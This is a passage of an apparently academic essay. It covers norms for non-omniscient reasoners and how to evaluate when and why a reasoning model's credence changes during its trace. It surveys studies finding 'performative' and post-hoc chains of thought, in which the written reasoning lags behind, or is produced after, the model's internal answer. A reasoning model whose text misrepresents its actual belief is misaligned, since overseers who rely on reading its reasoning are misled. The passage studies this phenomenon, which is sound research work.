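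The main objection is that this standard may forbid nothing. Dogramaci raises it against a similar view, Robbie Williams's doxastic probabilism, which counts every world that might be the actual one by the person's own lights. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, a 50% chance of snow, and a 75% chance of at least one of them. He would be incoherent if he also believed that it can't do both, but an interpreter can always say that, for him, it might. Likewise, a student who accepts a proof's premises and understands every step can doubt the conclusion without fault, as long as for him it might still be false.

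Pettigrew replies that Dogramaci conflates two claims. There may be no sentence that everyone must be certain of, but each person may still have to be certain of some sentences. A logic teacher who has derived a formula many times has ruled out the worlds in which it is false. If a slip leaves her with a credence of 0.5 in the formula, she is irrational by Hacking's standard. This reply works only if ruling out a world is different from losing confidence in it.

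Calculation and credence are easier to observe separately in a reasoning model than in a person, because the trace contains the calculation and forced answering gives the credence. If the trace includes a checked line "19 × 389 = 7,391" and the model still gives "7,391 is prime" a probability of 0.6, the evaluator has good grounds to criticize the model. She still has to decide what counts as ruling out a world, which Pettigrew leaves largely open. One option he mentions is to require a reliable process, meaning one that tends not to exclude the truth. Under that standard, a model that usually multiplies correctly could count as having ruled out "10,733 is prime" by mistakenly writing "3 × 3,577 = 10,733", even though 10,733 is prime.

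### When thinking is worth its cost

On Hacking's standard alone, a student who never draws a truth table is never incoherent. To say when such ignorance is blameworthy, Hacking and Pettigrew both turn to a theorem of I. J. Good's about the value of information. Suppose a person has to make a choice on Wednesday and could learn on Tuesday which of the propositions $E_1, \dots, E_k$ is true. By her own present credences, she can expect to choose at least as well if she learns it, and better if it might change her choice. Let $a$ be the best option by her present credences, $a_i$ the best option after learning $E_i$, and $u$ the value of an option's outcome. If learning costs $r$, she ought to do it when

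$$\sum_{i} \sum_{w \in E_i} Cr(w)\, u(a_i, w) \; - \; \sum_{w} Cr(w)\, u(a, w) \; > \; r$$

This gives the right answer in Savage's case. A guess at the digit is right one time in ten, so a $10 prize is worth $1 to someone who guesses and $10 to someone who knows. Calculating the digit is therefore worth up to $9, so she should guess if the calculation costs $50 and calculate if it costs one cent.

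The same calculation applies to a reasoning trace. After seven failed divisions, the model's credence in "prime" is 0.62, so its best answer is "yes". One in 19 of the numbers that survive those divisions is divisible by 19, and for those numbers the next division turns a wrong "yes" into a right "no". That division is therefore worth about a twentieth of the value of a right answer. Trying all the remaining primes up to 83 would settle whether the number is prime, which is worth 0.38 of a right answer and takes at most sixteen divisions. If written divisions take little compute, a model that stopped after dividing by 17 and answered "yes" would be at fault, even if the number turned out to be prime.

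Applying the sum to one step at a time can mislead. When the model has tried dividing only by 2, its credence in "prime" is 0.22 and its best answer is "no". The best answer will still be "no" whatever the result of dividing by 3, so that division has no value on its own. An evaluator who valued each sentence of a trace separately would judge the early steps of a good search worthless. In another version of the theorem, the gain is expected accuracy instead of a better choice, so any step that might change the credence has some value, including the division by 3.

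The same reasoning takes some reasoners more effort than others, and the standard allows for that. In Pettigrew's example, doubting one of De Morgan's laws (basic rules about "not", "and" and "or") may be irrational for a teacher who has worked through the derivation a hundred times but reasonable for a first-year student. Similarly, a large model can be at fault for an error that is excusable in a small one.

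A harder problem is that the calculation requires credences about how one's own thinking will turn out, and doing it also takes thought. A reasoner that first calculates whether the calculation is worth doing starts a regress. An evaluator is better placed because she can do the calculation afterwards, using success rates and compute use that she has measured on many similar problems.

### Keeping the axioms

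One can also answer Savage by keeping the axioms and changing the question. Good imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who knows more than the statistician and shares only part of that knowledge. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discuss this as one of three strategies for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics.

Suppose a square is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the edge. The square covers $2/\pi$ of the circle, or about 0.637. Someone who knows her geometry and throws points into the circle at random should, by the axioms, already be certain of every digit of that proportion, so she can't learn anything about pi by counting the hits. If an assistant instead tells her only that some fixed proportion of the points will land in a target, she can have coherent credences about that proportion and improve them with every throw.

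She has learned about a proportion without identifying it. To win a bet on pi, she has to add that this proportion is $2/\pi$, and once she does, the axioms again require her to know every digit of pi. There is also no rule for how much the assistant should hide. Evaluators use the same method more often than it may seem. The figures of 0.11 and 0.62 for 7,391 are about a typical number of its size, and evaluators get them by ignoring which number it is.

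Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane have also developed measures of how incoherent a person is. The basic idea is to divide the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by the money at stake. The person in the earlier example, with credences of 0.75 in $A$ and 0.30 in its negation, lost $5 on tickets costing $105, or about 5 cents per dollar. If she lowers her credence in the negation to 0.26, she is still incoherent, but the loss falls to about 1 cent per dollar. Such a measure can therefore show that reasoning improved a set of credences without making it perfect, as one would expect of most traces.

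But such a measure reflects only the size of a fault, not how hard the fault was to see. A credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law gets the same score as a credence of 0.6 in "it will rain or it won't". The first is normal for a student who is new to the formula, while the second suggests that she has not understood the question. An evaluator who uses degrees of incoherence therefore needs a separate account of difficulty.

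### Inferences within reach

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, think the difficulty of reasoning is what matters most. They object that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology she can build from her few sentences, including very long ones. They add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited time and effort for reasoning in the language they have, not because their vocabulary is small. The same criticism could apply to Haim Gaifman's proposal, which also limits the sentences a person reasons with at any one time.

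Hacking suggested that a fair bookmaker should know no more logic than the person he bets against. Eells objected that this standard is too permissive, because a person would count as rational as long as she was unaware of her incoherence, however glaring it was.

Skipper and Bjerring show that the compromise of requiring only obvious inferences, such as the step from "it is raining" to "it is raining or snowing", leads back to logical omniscience. Suppose that $A$ entails $B$ by a long proof, and that in some world $A$ holds and $B$ does not. The proof can be written as a chain of obvious steps, $A, S_1, S_2, \dots, B$. Some line in the chain must be the first to fail in that world, and that line follows from earlier ones by an obvious step. So a world that breaks any entailment breaks an obvious one. If we exclude every world that breaks an obvious inference, only the logically possible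 worlds remain, and the person is omniscient again.

They place no logical requirement on what a person believes at a given moment, and instead describe what she can come to believe by reasoning from there. They fix a set of inference rules and say that $A$ $n$-entails $B$ if at most $n$ applications of the rules lead from $A$ to $B$. Suppose the only rule is that a conjunction yields each of its parts. Then "($A$ and $B$) and ($A$ and $B$)" yields "$A$ and $B$" in one step, and "$A$ and $B$" yields $A$ in one step, but getting from the first sentence to $A$ takes two. A chain of short inferences need not itself be short, so the collapse does not occur. They then prove that if a person has credence $x$ in $A$, and $A$ $n$-entails $B$, some sequence of at most $n$ steps would leave her with a credence of at least $x$ in $B$.

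This standard handles the two answers about 7,391 sensibly. Without room to write, the model had too few steps to reach "no", so answering "yes" was not a failure of logical competence. It could reach "no" once it had room for eight divisions.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes what a reasoner can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that if "ought" implies "can", the framework at least shows which inferences nobody may demand. They also doubt that a formal theory should require particular inferences, since a person who drew every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. This is a reasonable defence, but it means an evaluator can use the framework only to excuse a model for missing an inference, never to fault it. Pettigrew treats the two projects as complementary, and Good's theorem seems to supply what the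 framework lacks, because it identifies which reachable inferences were worth making.

Counting steps also requires a list of rules, and Skipper and Bjerring deliberately leave open which rules are on it. A language model does not come with such a list, so the only way to find out what it can do in one step is to test it. For example, it may multiply two-digit numbers in a single step but need several lines for five-digit ones.

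### Norms for the reasoning itself

Dogramaci begins his own solution with David Christensen's example of Kelly, a hiker who believes that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but has not concluded that she is in danger. Christensen takes her mistake to suggest that a perfectly rational person would believe everything their beliefs entail. Dogramaci draws a narrower lesson. He follows Gilbert Harman in holding that people should avoid cluttering their minds with consequences, and that they must believe a recognized or simple consequence only when they are interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, though she does not need to take an interest in Fermat's theorem.

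The user's question largely determines which logical consequences a model is accountable for recognizing. If a user asks whether 7,391 is prime, the model is accountable for consequences that bear on primality and can ignore the many others that follow from the rules of arithmetic.

Dogramaci also wants norms for the steps of reasoning, not just for the credences a person ends up with. One such norm, slightly simplified, applies when you are considering $p$ and $q$, are in a position to know that $p$ is true only if $q$ is, and are less confident of $q$ than of $p$. You must then raise your credence in $q$ or lower your credence in $p$, on the basis of that knowledge. For example, a model with credence 0.9 that 3 divides 7,391 and credence 0.2 that 7,391 is composite must change at least one of them. The norm doesn't specify which, but here the model should lower the first, because 3 does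 not divide 7,391.

The words "on the basis of" make this standard stricter than its rivals. A model might bring its two credences into line by chance, or because an unrelated phrase in the trace shifted one of them. Its credences would then be coherent, but the model would not have complied with the norm. An evaluator therefore can't judge whether the change was rational from the credences alone, and also needs to know whether the reasoning caused it.

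The weakness is the phrase "in a position to know". Dogramaci admits that it has no obvious analysis, and it doesn't cover mistakes, because nobody can know something false. The model that wrote 10,733 = 3 × 3,577 was never in a position to know that 10,733 is composite, so no norm required it to switch to "not prime". But Dogramaci states few conditions under which raising a credence is forbidden, so it is unclear whether any norm forbade the switch. He mentions replacing "know" with "rationally believe", which would cover reasonable mistakes but would reopen the question of what is rational.

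Christensen also compares the ideally rational person to an ideal chess player, whom no human can match. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move every turn, whereas a believer may have no opinion on a question. An evaluator who forces a model to answer removes that option. If the evaluator cuts a trace halfway and gets an answer that clashes with the lines above it, the model might have offered no opinion at that point had it been allowed to. Letting it answer "not settled yet" would help to distinguish a conflict in its beliefs from a conflict that the method produced.

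### A market in sentences

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also started from the Dutch book argument but limited how fast the bookmaker can compute. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and keeps revising those probabilities.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the idea in terms of a stock market. Each sentence $\phi$ has a share that is worth $1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$, written $P_n(\phi)$, is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and adds each sentence it proves to a list. A trader is a program that reads the day's prices and places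 orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

A trader's holdings on a given day have one value for each way of making sentences true or false that fits what the prover has shown so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have no upper limit but never fall below some fixed floor, so that it risks a limited amount and can win an unlimited amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

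This condition implies that every price converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also obey the probability axioms. Prices can reflect a pattern before the proofs arrive. Suppose an efficient program produces a series of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ whose proofs get longer and longer. The price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ then approaches 1, possibly long before the prover gets to $\phi_n$, because if the price stayed low, a trader could keep buying shares and wait for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to begin trusting the next one.

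For remote digits of pi with no efficient shortcut for computing them, as in Savage's example, the market's probability that the digit is a 7 approaches 0.1, as it should. By the market's own estimates, its later prices will also be neither higher nor lower on balance, which is a logical counterpart of the martingale property.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive a great deal from a single requirement, but they acknowledge drawbacks. Their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or as $n$ grows, with poor bounds on how long this takes. They are also unsure whether the algorithm makes good use of old evidence, which is most of the evidence available in a reasoning trace.

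The logical induction criterion cannot be used to judge a single trace, because it constrains prices only in the limit. A trader can win only a finite amount in a finite number of days, so a market that meets the criterion would still meet it if the prices of its first million days were replaced with random numbers. Any credences a model reports in a finite trace could likewise be the opening days of a perfect logical inductor, so the criterion never counts against a particular change of answer. A standard that applies only in the limit forbids nothing in a finite trace because the reasoner could always improve later, whereas Hacking's critics said that his standard forbids nothing because a person can always keep another possibility open.

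An opponent with limited computing power can still serve as a standard despite this objection, because an evaluator can make the limit concrete. The evaluator can give a simple program a fixed amount of computation and let it bet against a model's credences on a few thousand questions. If the program wins money on questions it has not seen before, the model has missed a pattern that was easy to find. That is evidence about the model's reasoning in general, but not about any particular trace.

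### What one can demand of a finite trace

A workable standard for a reasoning model is that its credences contain no incoherence or bias that an easy check would have revealed. A check counts as easy if it takes few steps relative to the value of a right answer, as in Good's calculation, and if the model is able to do it. An evaluator can test the model's ability by asking it to carry out the check on its own. This second condition keeps the evaluator from blaming a small model for missing something that only a larger one could see.

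The first "yes" on 7,391 meets this demand if the model had to answer at once, because finding the factor 19 took eight divisions. The switch to "not prime" on 10,733 does not meet it. The supposed factors, 3 and 3,577, end in 3 and 7, so their product must end in 1, but 10,733 ends in 3. A model that can multiply 3 by 7 could have caught the error in one line. The model that added the digits of 7,391 and got 21 also fails, although its final answer is correct, because adding four digits again takes almost no work. A forty-line proof with one subtle gap might meet the demand even if its conclusion is false.

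Detecting bias takes more than one trace. A single rise in confidence in "not prime" may be just what the divisions supported. But if a model's reasoning about such numbers nearly always leaves it more confident in "not prime" than when it started, whichever numbers it gets, then it could have started out more confident without any extra computation.

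## Finding when the answer changed and whether the reasoning changed it

The standards above apply to a change of credence, so an evaluator has to find the change before judging it. Suppose a trace about whether 7,391 is prime contains eight divisions and ends in "no". If the model would have answered "yes" at some point before the eighth division and "no" at some point after it, its answer changed, and the division may justify the change. If it would have answered "no" before writing anything, the eight divisions did not change its answer. Two models could write this same trace word for word even if only one of them changed its answer while writing.

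### Four ways to measure a belief partway through a trace

The most direct method is forced answering, which cuts the trace short to get $F_k$. It shows what the model can conclude from the text so far, which may be more than it had concluded while writing. If the last line before the cut is "19 × 389 = 7,391", the model may draw a conclusion from it only because the researcher asked for one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, add that the opening words of the answer push a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

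Resampling continuations from the same point gives the forecast $p_k$ instead. The two measures can differ widely, as an early comparison shows. It used Qwen1.5 models from 2024, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no training for reasoning, on short chains of arithmetic with three answer options. When the original trace was right, nearly all the continuations also reached the right answer, wherever they started, except in the smallest model. But the models' forced answers 60 to 80% of the way through the trace were barely better than at the start.

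A probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer without interrupting the model. Its input is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes each token. Researchers train the probe on activations recorded from many traces.

If a probe fails, the model may still have a belief that the probe could not find. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes probes on Gemma-3 27B that read the activations of one token at a time. On 500 two-option questions, their accuracy stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also got near-chance results from single-token probes on two larger models. But a probe that weighed and combined the activations of all the tokens so far could often predict the answer early.

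Success can mislead as well, because the classifier learns to predict where the trace will end. The best possible prediction from everything written so far is

$$\Pr(\text{final answer} = a \mid q, c_{1:k}) = p_k(a)$$

so a perfect probe would simply reproduce the resampling forecast. Real probes are too simple to carry out eight divisions of their own, which limits the problem. If a simple classifier finds the answer in the activations, the model has probably done most of the work already, though the classifier may also have picked up a clue that merely correlates with the answer.

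The remaining method is to have another language model read the partial trace and rate what it suggests. Such a judge sees only what the text reveals. It may miss a belief that the model has not put into words, or take a confident tone for a confident belief. It may also solve the question itself and credit the model with the solution. Boppana and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer. (The Martingale Score, a test of whether changes of belief are predictable, also relies on a judge's ratings.)

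These methods can show when an answer changed, but they give much less evidence of why. Forced answering gives the most, because it intervenes on the trace by cutting it short. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the rest of the text to reach it. To learn more, a researcher has to replace part of the trace with something false, or overwrite some of the model's activations, and see whether the answer changes.

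### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning traces from four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, all released in 2025. The main figures are for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, which changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. The step after which the measured answer no longer changes is called the commitment point.

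These averages appear to come from smoothed data. The raw answers flickered a great deal, and a typical multiple-choice trace from Qwen3-4B contained about two brief reversals, in which the model left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences. On questions with a numeric answer there were more than three. To remove these reversals, Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only once it has lasted for $k$ sentences in a row:

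$$\tilde{A}_i = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if } A_i = A_{i-1} = \dots = A_{i-k+1} \\ \tilde{A}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_i$ is the forced answer after sentence $i$, and $\tilde{A}_i$ is the smoothed one. With $k = 3$, a short trace might look like this:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | C | B | C | D | D | D | D |
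| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

Smoothing reduces the three switches in the raw sequence to one, which appears two sentences late. On multiple-choice questions, smoothing reduced Qwen3-4B's average number of switches per trace from 3.59 to 0.61.

Datta and colleagues regard the brief reversals as local instability. Many probably are, but a model that takes an objection seriously for two sentences and then rebuts it would produce the same pattern, and smoothing removes that too. Smoothing can also remove a real change of answer. If a model finds in its second-to-last sentence that 19 divides 7,391, it gives the new answer only twice before the trace ends, so with $k = 3$ the smoothed answer is still "yes".

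The 32% is an average over very different tasks, some of which depended heavily on the model's reasoning and some hardly at all. After smoothing, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on about 76% of the numeric questions, a third of the multiple-choice questions, and about 1% of the tasks that asked it to pick a software tool. Datta and colleagues also tested harder questions, and the answer changed after smoothing in 51% of cases on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and in 73% on a 2026 mathematics competition. Deleting the whole trace lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 15 points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 points on the numeric ones.

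An unchanged answer also doesn't show that a model's belief stayed the same. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability. If a model is choosing between two options and its probability for B goes from 0.51 to 0.49 and back, this method records two changes of answer, though the belief hardly moved. If the probability climbs from 0.51 to 0.99 over a long proof, the method records no change at all. The share of questions on which Qwen3-4B's credences moved is therefore probably well above 32%.

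The 760 tokens after the last switch may not have been wasted, because the commitment point is visible only in hindsight. A model that has found a factor and multiplies it out again might discover a slip. In traces where it does and changes its answer, the last switch comes later, so the text after the last switch contains, by definition, only checks that left the answer unchanged. By Good's theorem, a check can be worth making because it might change the answer, even if it turns out not to.

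However, some of this text is predictably redundant before the model writes it. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one, and stopped Qwen3-4B when the probe was confident enough. On numeric questions, one setting saved 836 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Stopping at random points saved a similar number of tokens, 952, but lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's activations evidently contain information about whether its answer will change again, but the model does not fully use this information to determine when to stop writing.

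### How far the text lags behind the model

A trace can mislead its reader about when the answer changed, even when the reasoning matters. Boppana and colleagues studied this in the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and in GPT-OSS 120B (also from 2025). They compared two methods that draw on the model itself, forced answers and probes, with a judge given only the text. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

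On MMLU, probes and forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before the judge could find that choice in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measure this contrast as the difference between the slopes of the probe's accuracy and the judge's accuracy along the trace, which for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond.

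If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, a probe that is right 90% of the time throughout and a judge whose accuracy climbs steadily from 50% to 90% give a difference of 0.4. Because the measure tracks how much the gap closes, a probe that stayed exactly 30 points ahead of the judge throughout would score 0, even though the text never caught up. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so in that model the text lagged noticeably on hard questions too.

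Boppana and colleagues call text that hides a settled belief "performative". Their explanation is more modest than the word, which suggests a show put on for the reader. In their account, training mainly rewards a model for the outcome, and nothing in that reward makes it tell the reader early that it is already sure.

Boppana and colleagues had the judge mark three kinds of shift in R1's MMLU traces: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They classed a trace as confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step, as it did in 215 of 522 traces. Confident traces contained 0.020 shifts per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. If the reasoning were only a show, the model would presumably write "wait" as often when it was sure as when it was in doubt.

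The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* makes the stronger claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" where probes show large shifts of belief. A twofold difference is much weaker than that, since a confident trace of 100 steps would still contain two turns on average, compared with four or five in other traces of that length. The comparison group also includes every trace in which the probe ever dipped below 90%, whether or not the belief shifted much.

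The timing results are mixed as well. If a turn in the text reflects or causes a change of belief, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for jumps of at least 20 points in the probe's confidence between consecutive steps, and for turns within ten steps of those jumps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as elsewhere, as if the text reflected a change that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turns tended to come before jumps, as if the writing drove the change. The patterns also varied with the window size and threshold, so a "wait" in the text is a poor guide to when the belief changed.

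Two of R1's traces show the extremes. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, R1 reasoned from Python 2 syntax, and the probe's confidence in the matching answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction switched at the same time. The question had specified Python 3 from the start, so old evidence prompted this change of belief, much as it did Einstein's.

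### Changes that happen in one sentence

Scalena and colleagues, writing in June 2026, looked only at traces in which reasoning had clearly helped. They dropped every question that the model answered correctly at once, and every trace that raised its confidence by less than 0.5. Their models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, the last of which came out in 2026. After each sentence $i$ they forced an answer and recorded the probability $m_i$ of the leading option. What they call the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

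$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(m_i - m_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence did not build up gradually. A good reasoner's confidence should behave this way on many problems. When a reasoner looks for factors of 7,391 by trying the primes in order, each failed division changes its confidence a little, and then the eighth division, by 19, succeeds and settles the answer.

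Gemma 4 often committed to its final answer after 13 to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after that point "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has no effect on the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, much of this text was hedging and rechecking.

They tested this label by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on a 2025 mathematics competition, adding or subtracting up to 5. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference, because in the first test they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text in which to notice and correct the errors.

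With half of the later numbers corrupted, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs. The later text can therefore change the answer, so it is not epiphenomenal in the strict sense. Without the corruption, the answer had stopped changing because the later text agreed with it. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may have other uses, such as adjusting confidence or preparing for a follow-up question.

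In a larger survey, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) measured how often a model's text matches its belief. They tested nine open models on seven sets of questions. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most were from 2024 and 2025. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to activations from its inner layers to get a probability for each possible next token. They counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The text and the probability measure agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

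That figure does not mean that 62% of the reasoning is honest, because the method follows only the correct answer and so counts a model heading confidently for a wrong answer as uncommitted. The method also records perfect agreement on any stretch where the model has neither found the correct answer nor written it. The average covers results from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy questions.

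In 58% of the mismatches Li and colleagues found, the measured belief had stopped changing while the text still read as deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting a trace at one of them gave accuracy about 8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Three judge models that read only the text agreed well with one another on the kind of mismatch, but mostly chose a different kind from the one the internal measurements indicated.

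### Answers that exist before the trace begins

In the extreme case, called post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer before it writes anything and then produces an argument for it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests for this in five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, none trained specifically for reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, acceptable behaviour, sports and the order of objects in a row.

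Cox and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the last token before the trace, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They scored it by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and acceptable behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. On the ordering problems, where reasoning helped most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

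An answer can be predictable before the model has settled on it, so Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning traces with three dots. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of answers changed. The models therefore didn't need their traces for most of these questions. But a trace could still change their answers. When the researchers substituted traces containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, the models switched on 52 to 78% of the anachronism questions.

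Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, towards the wrong answer. The models often switched, and some invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but ignored them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. The experiment shows that this direction affects the answer. Whether it also shows the influence of a prior belief is less clear, because the push continued while the model wrote its final answer and may partly have acted on that word directly.

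Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in arithmetic, where the models they tested worked out the answer while writing the trace. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, they gave nine models from 2024, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read off the value of A or B. Before the trace began, the best probes found A in only 18 to 26% of cases, compared with 10% for a blind guess among ten digits. During the trace, they found it in 93 to 100%.

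To test what caused the final answer, Kudo and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a problem with different numbers and copied activations from one run into the other. The final answer often changed to match the other problem when they copied activations into the written reasoning, but rarely changed when they copied them into the problem statement.

In this experiment, a probe could find the value of B about half the time while Qwen2.5-7B was still reading the problem. But overwriting the activations in that part of the problem had almost no effect on the line "B = 5" that the model wrote later. The model had apparently partly computed the value while reading, then computed it afresh in the trace. So even if a probe can read an answer early on, the model may not use it later.

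### Whether difficulty explains the disagreement

Kudo and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. A model can often answer a question about sports from memory, but it has to work through a chain of sums. Cox's data support this, since the probes were weakest on the ordering problems, which also require stepwise work. The contrasts between numeric questions and tool choices in Datta's data, and between GPQA-Diamond and MMLU for R1, are also consistent with this explanation.

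Difficulty has to be judged separately for each model. Boppana and colleagues ran the same MMLU questions through R1 and smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. At the start of the trace, a probe on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) performed near chance, while a probe on R1 was already accurate. The same question can therefore require reasoning from one model and only recall from another. An evaluator can use $F_0$ to check directly whether a model has the answer before it writes.

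Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary, where a model settles on its answer, depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. But they had already removed every question that the model could answer at once. For the remaining questions, the boundary's position reflects both how long the model takes to settle on its answer and how much it writes afterward, and that amount may well differ between families. Difficulty could determine whether the answer changes at all, and training could determine how much text follows.

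The other complication is that Li and colleagues found text and belief to be less synchronized where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations of model and task. One would expect the reverse if difficulty were the explanation. However, the result depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. A trace can also be both necessary and badly timed. A model might need its first few sentences to find a route through a planning problem, then spend thirty more describing it.

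Training for reasoning may also matter. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the activations changed almost no answers. They suspect that reasoning models do more of their deciding in the trace. This is plausible, since reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to correct answers, but they tested only one reasoning model, and the method of pushing may not suit it.

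All the models in these experiments have openly available weights, which probes require, and only a few are from 2026. More capable models can answer harder questions without writing anything first, as Redwood's tests of GPT-5.5 showed. If the difficulty explanation is right, a newer model may not change its answer on questions where R1 or Qwen3 did. The share of questions on which an answer changes therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and evaluators will have to measure it again for each new model.

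### When there is no update to judge

If $F_k$ stays the same from the first sentence to the last, the model has made no update to judge. An evaluator can still ask whether the initial credence was accurate and coherent. She can also check the trace as a proof, since a valid derivation justifies its conclusion regardless of who wrote it or when they came to believe it. But the derivation didn't lead the model to its belief. Suppose a model is asked whether 7,391 is prime, answers "no" because most numbers of that size are composite, and then writes out 19 × 389. Its answer was a reasonable guess, and it added the proof afterward.

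A model can also be wrong to leave its credence unchanged. About eight in nine numbers near 7,391 are composite, so the guess "no" deserves a credence of about 0.89. After a factorization that has passed a check, the credence should be close to 1, and a model still at 0.89 has failed to update on its own trace. A record of leading answers would show "no" throughout whether or not the model updated, which is a good reason to record the whole distribution.

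An evaluator who finds that the answer didn't change during the trace can still test whether the trace could have changed it. She can replace "19 × 389" with a false line, such as a remainder of 4 on division by 19, continue the divisions to 83 with no factor found, and force an answer. If the model now answers "yes", the text could change its belief, as it could for many of the anachronism answers in Cox's experiment. If the model answers "no" whatever the trace contains, the trace is at best a justification written for the reader.

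Even that can be reasonable. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with limited computing time gains little by rederiving what it has already learned, and that it may do better to keep a confident first answer than to accept a faulty argument against it. Suppose a model has reliably memorized that 10,733 is prime, mistakenly writes 3 × 3,577 = 10,733 in its trace, and answers "prime" anyway. Its answer contradicts its text, and an evaluator who read only the text would call this a failure of logic. But if the model's memory for primes is more reliable than its unchecked multiplication, it was right to keep its answer.

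## Testing whether the change was predictable

An evaluator can test a change of credence without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model's credence in "7,391 is prime" is 0.62 partway through a trace. If the evaluator can predict from that number alone that the credence will, on average, end up higher, it should already have been above 0.62. Coherent credences have the martingale property, which means that the expected later credence equals the present one. The size of the next change may still be predictable, since a reasoner who has nearly finished can expect only small changes.

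### A steady climb and a collapse

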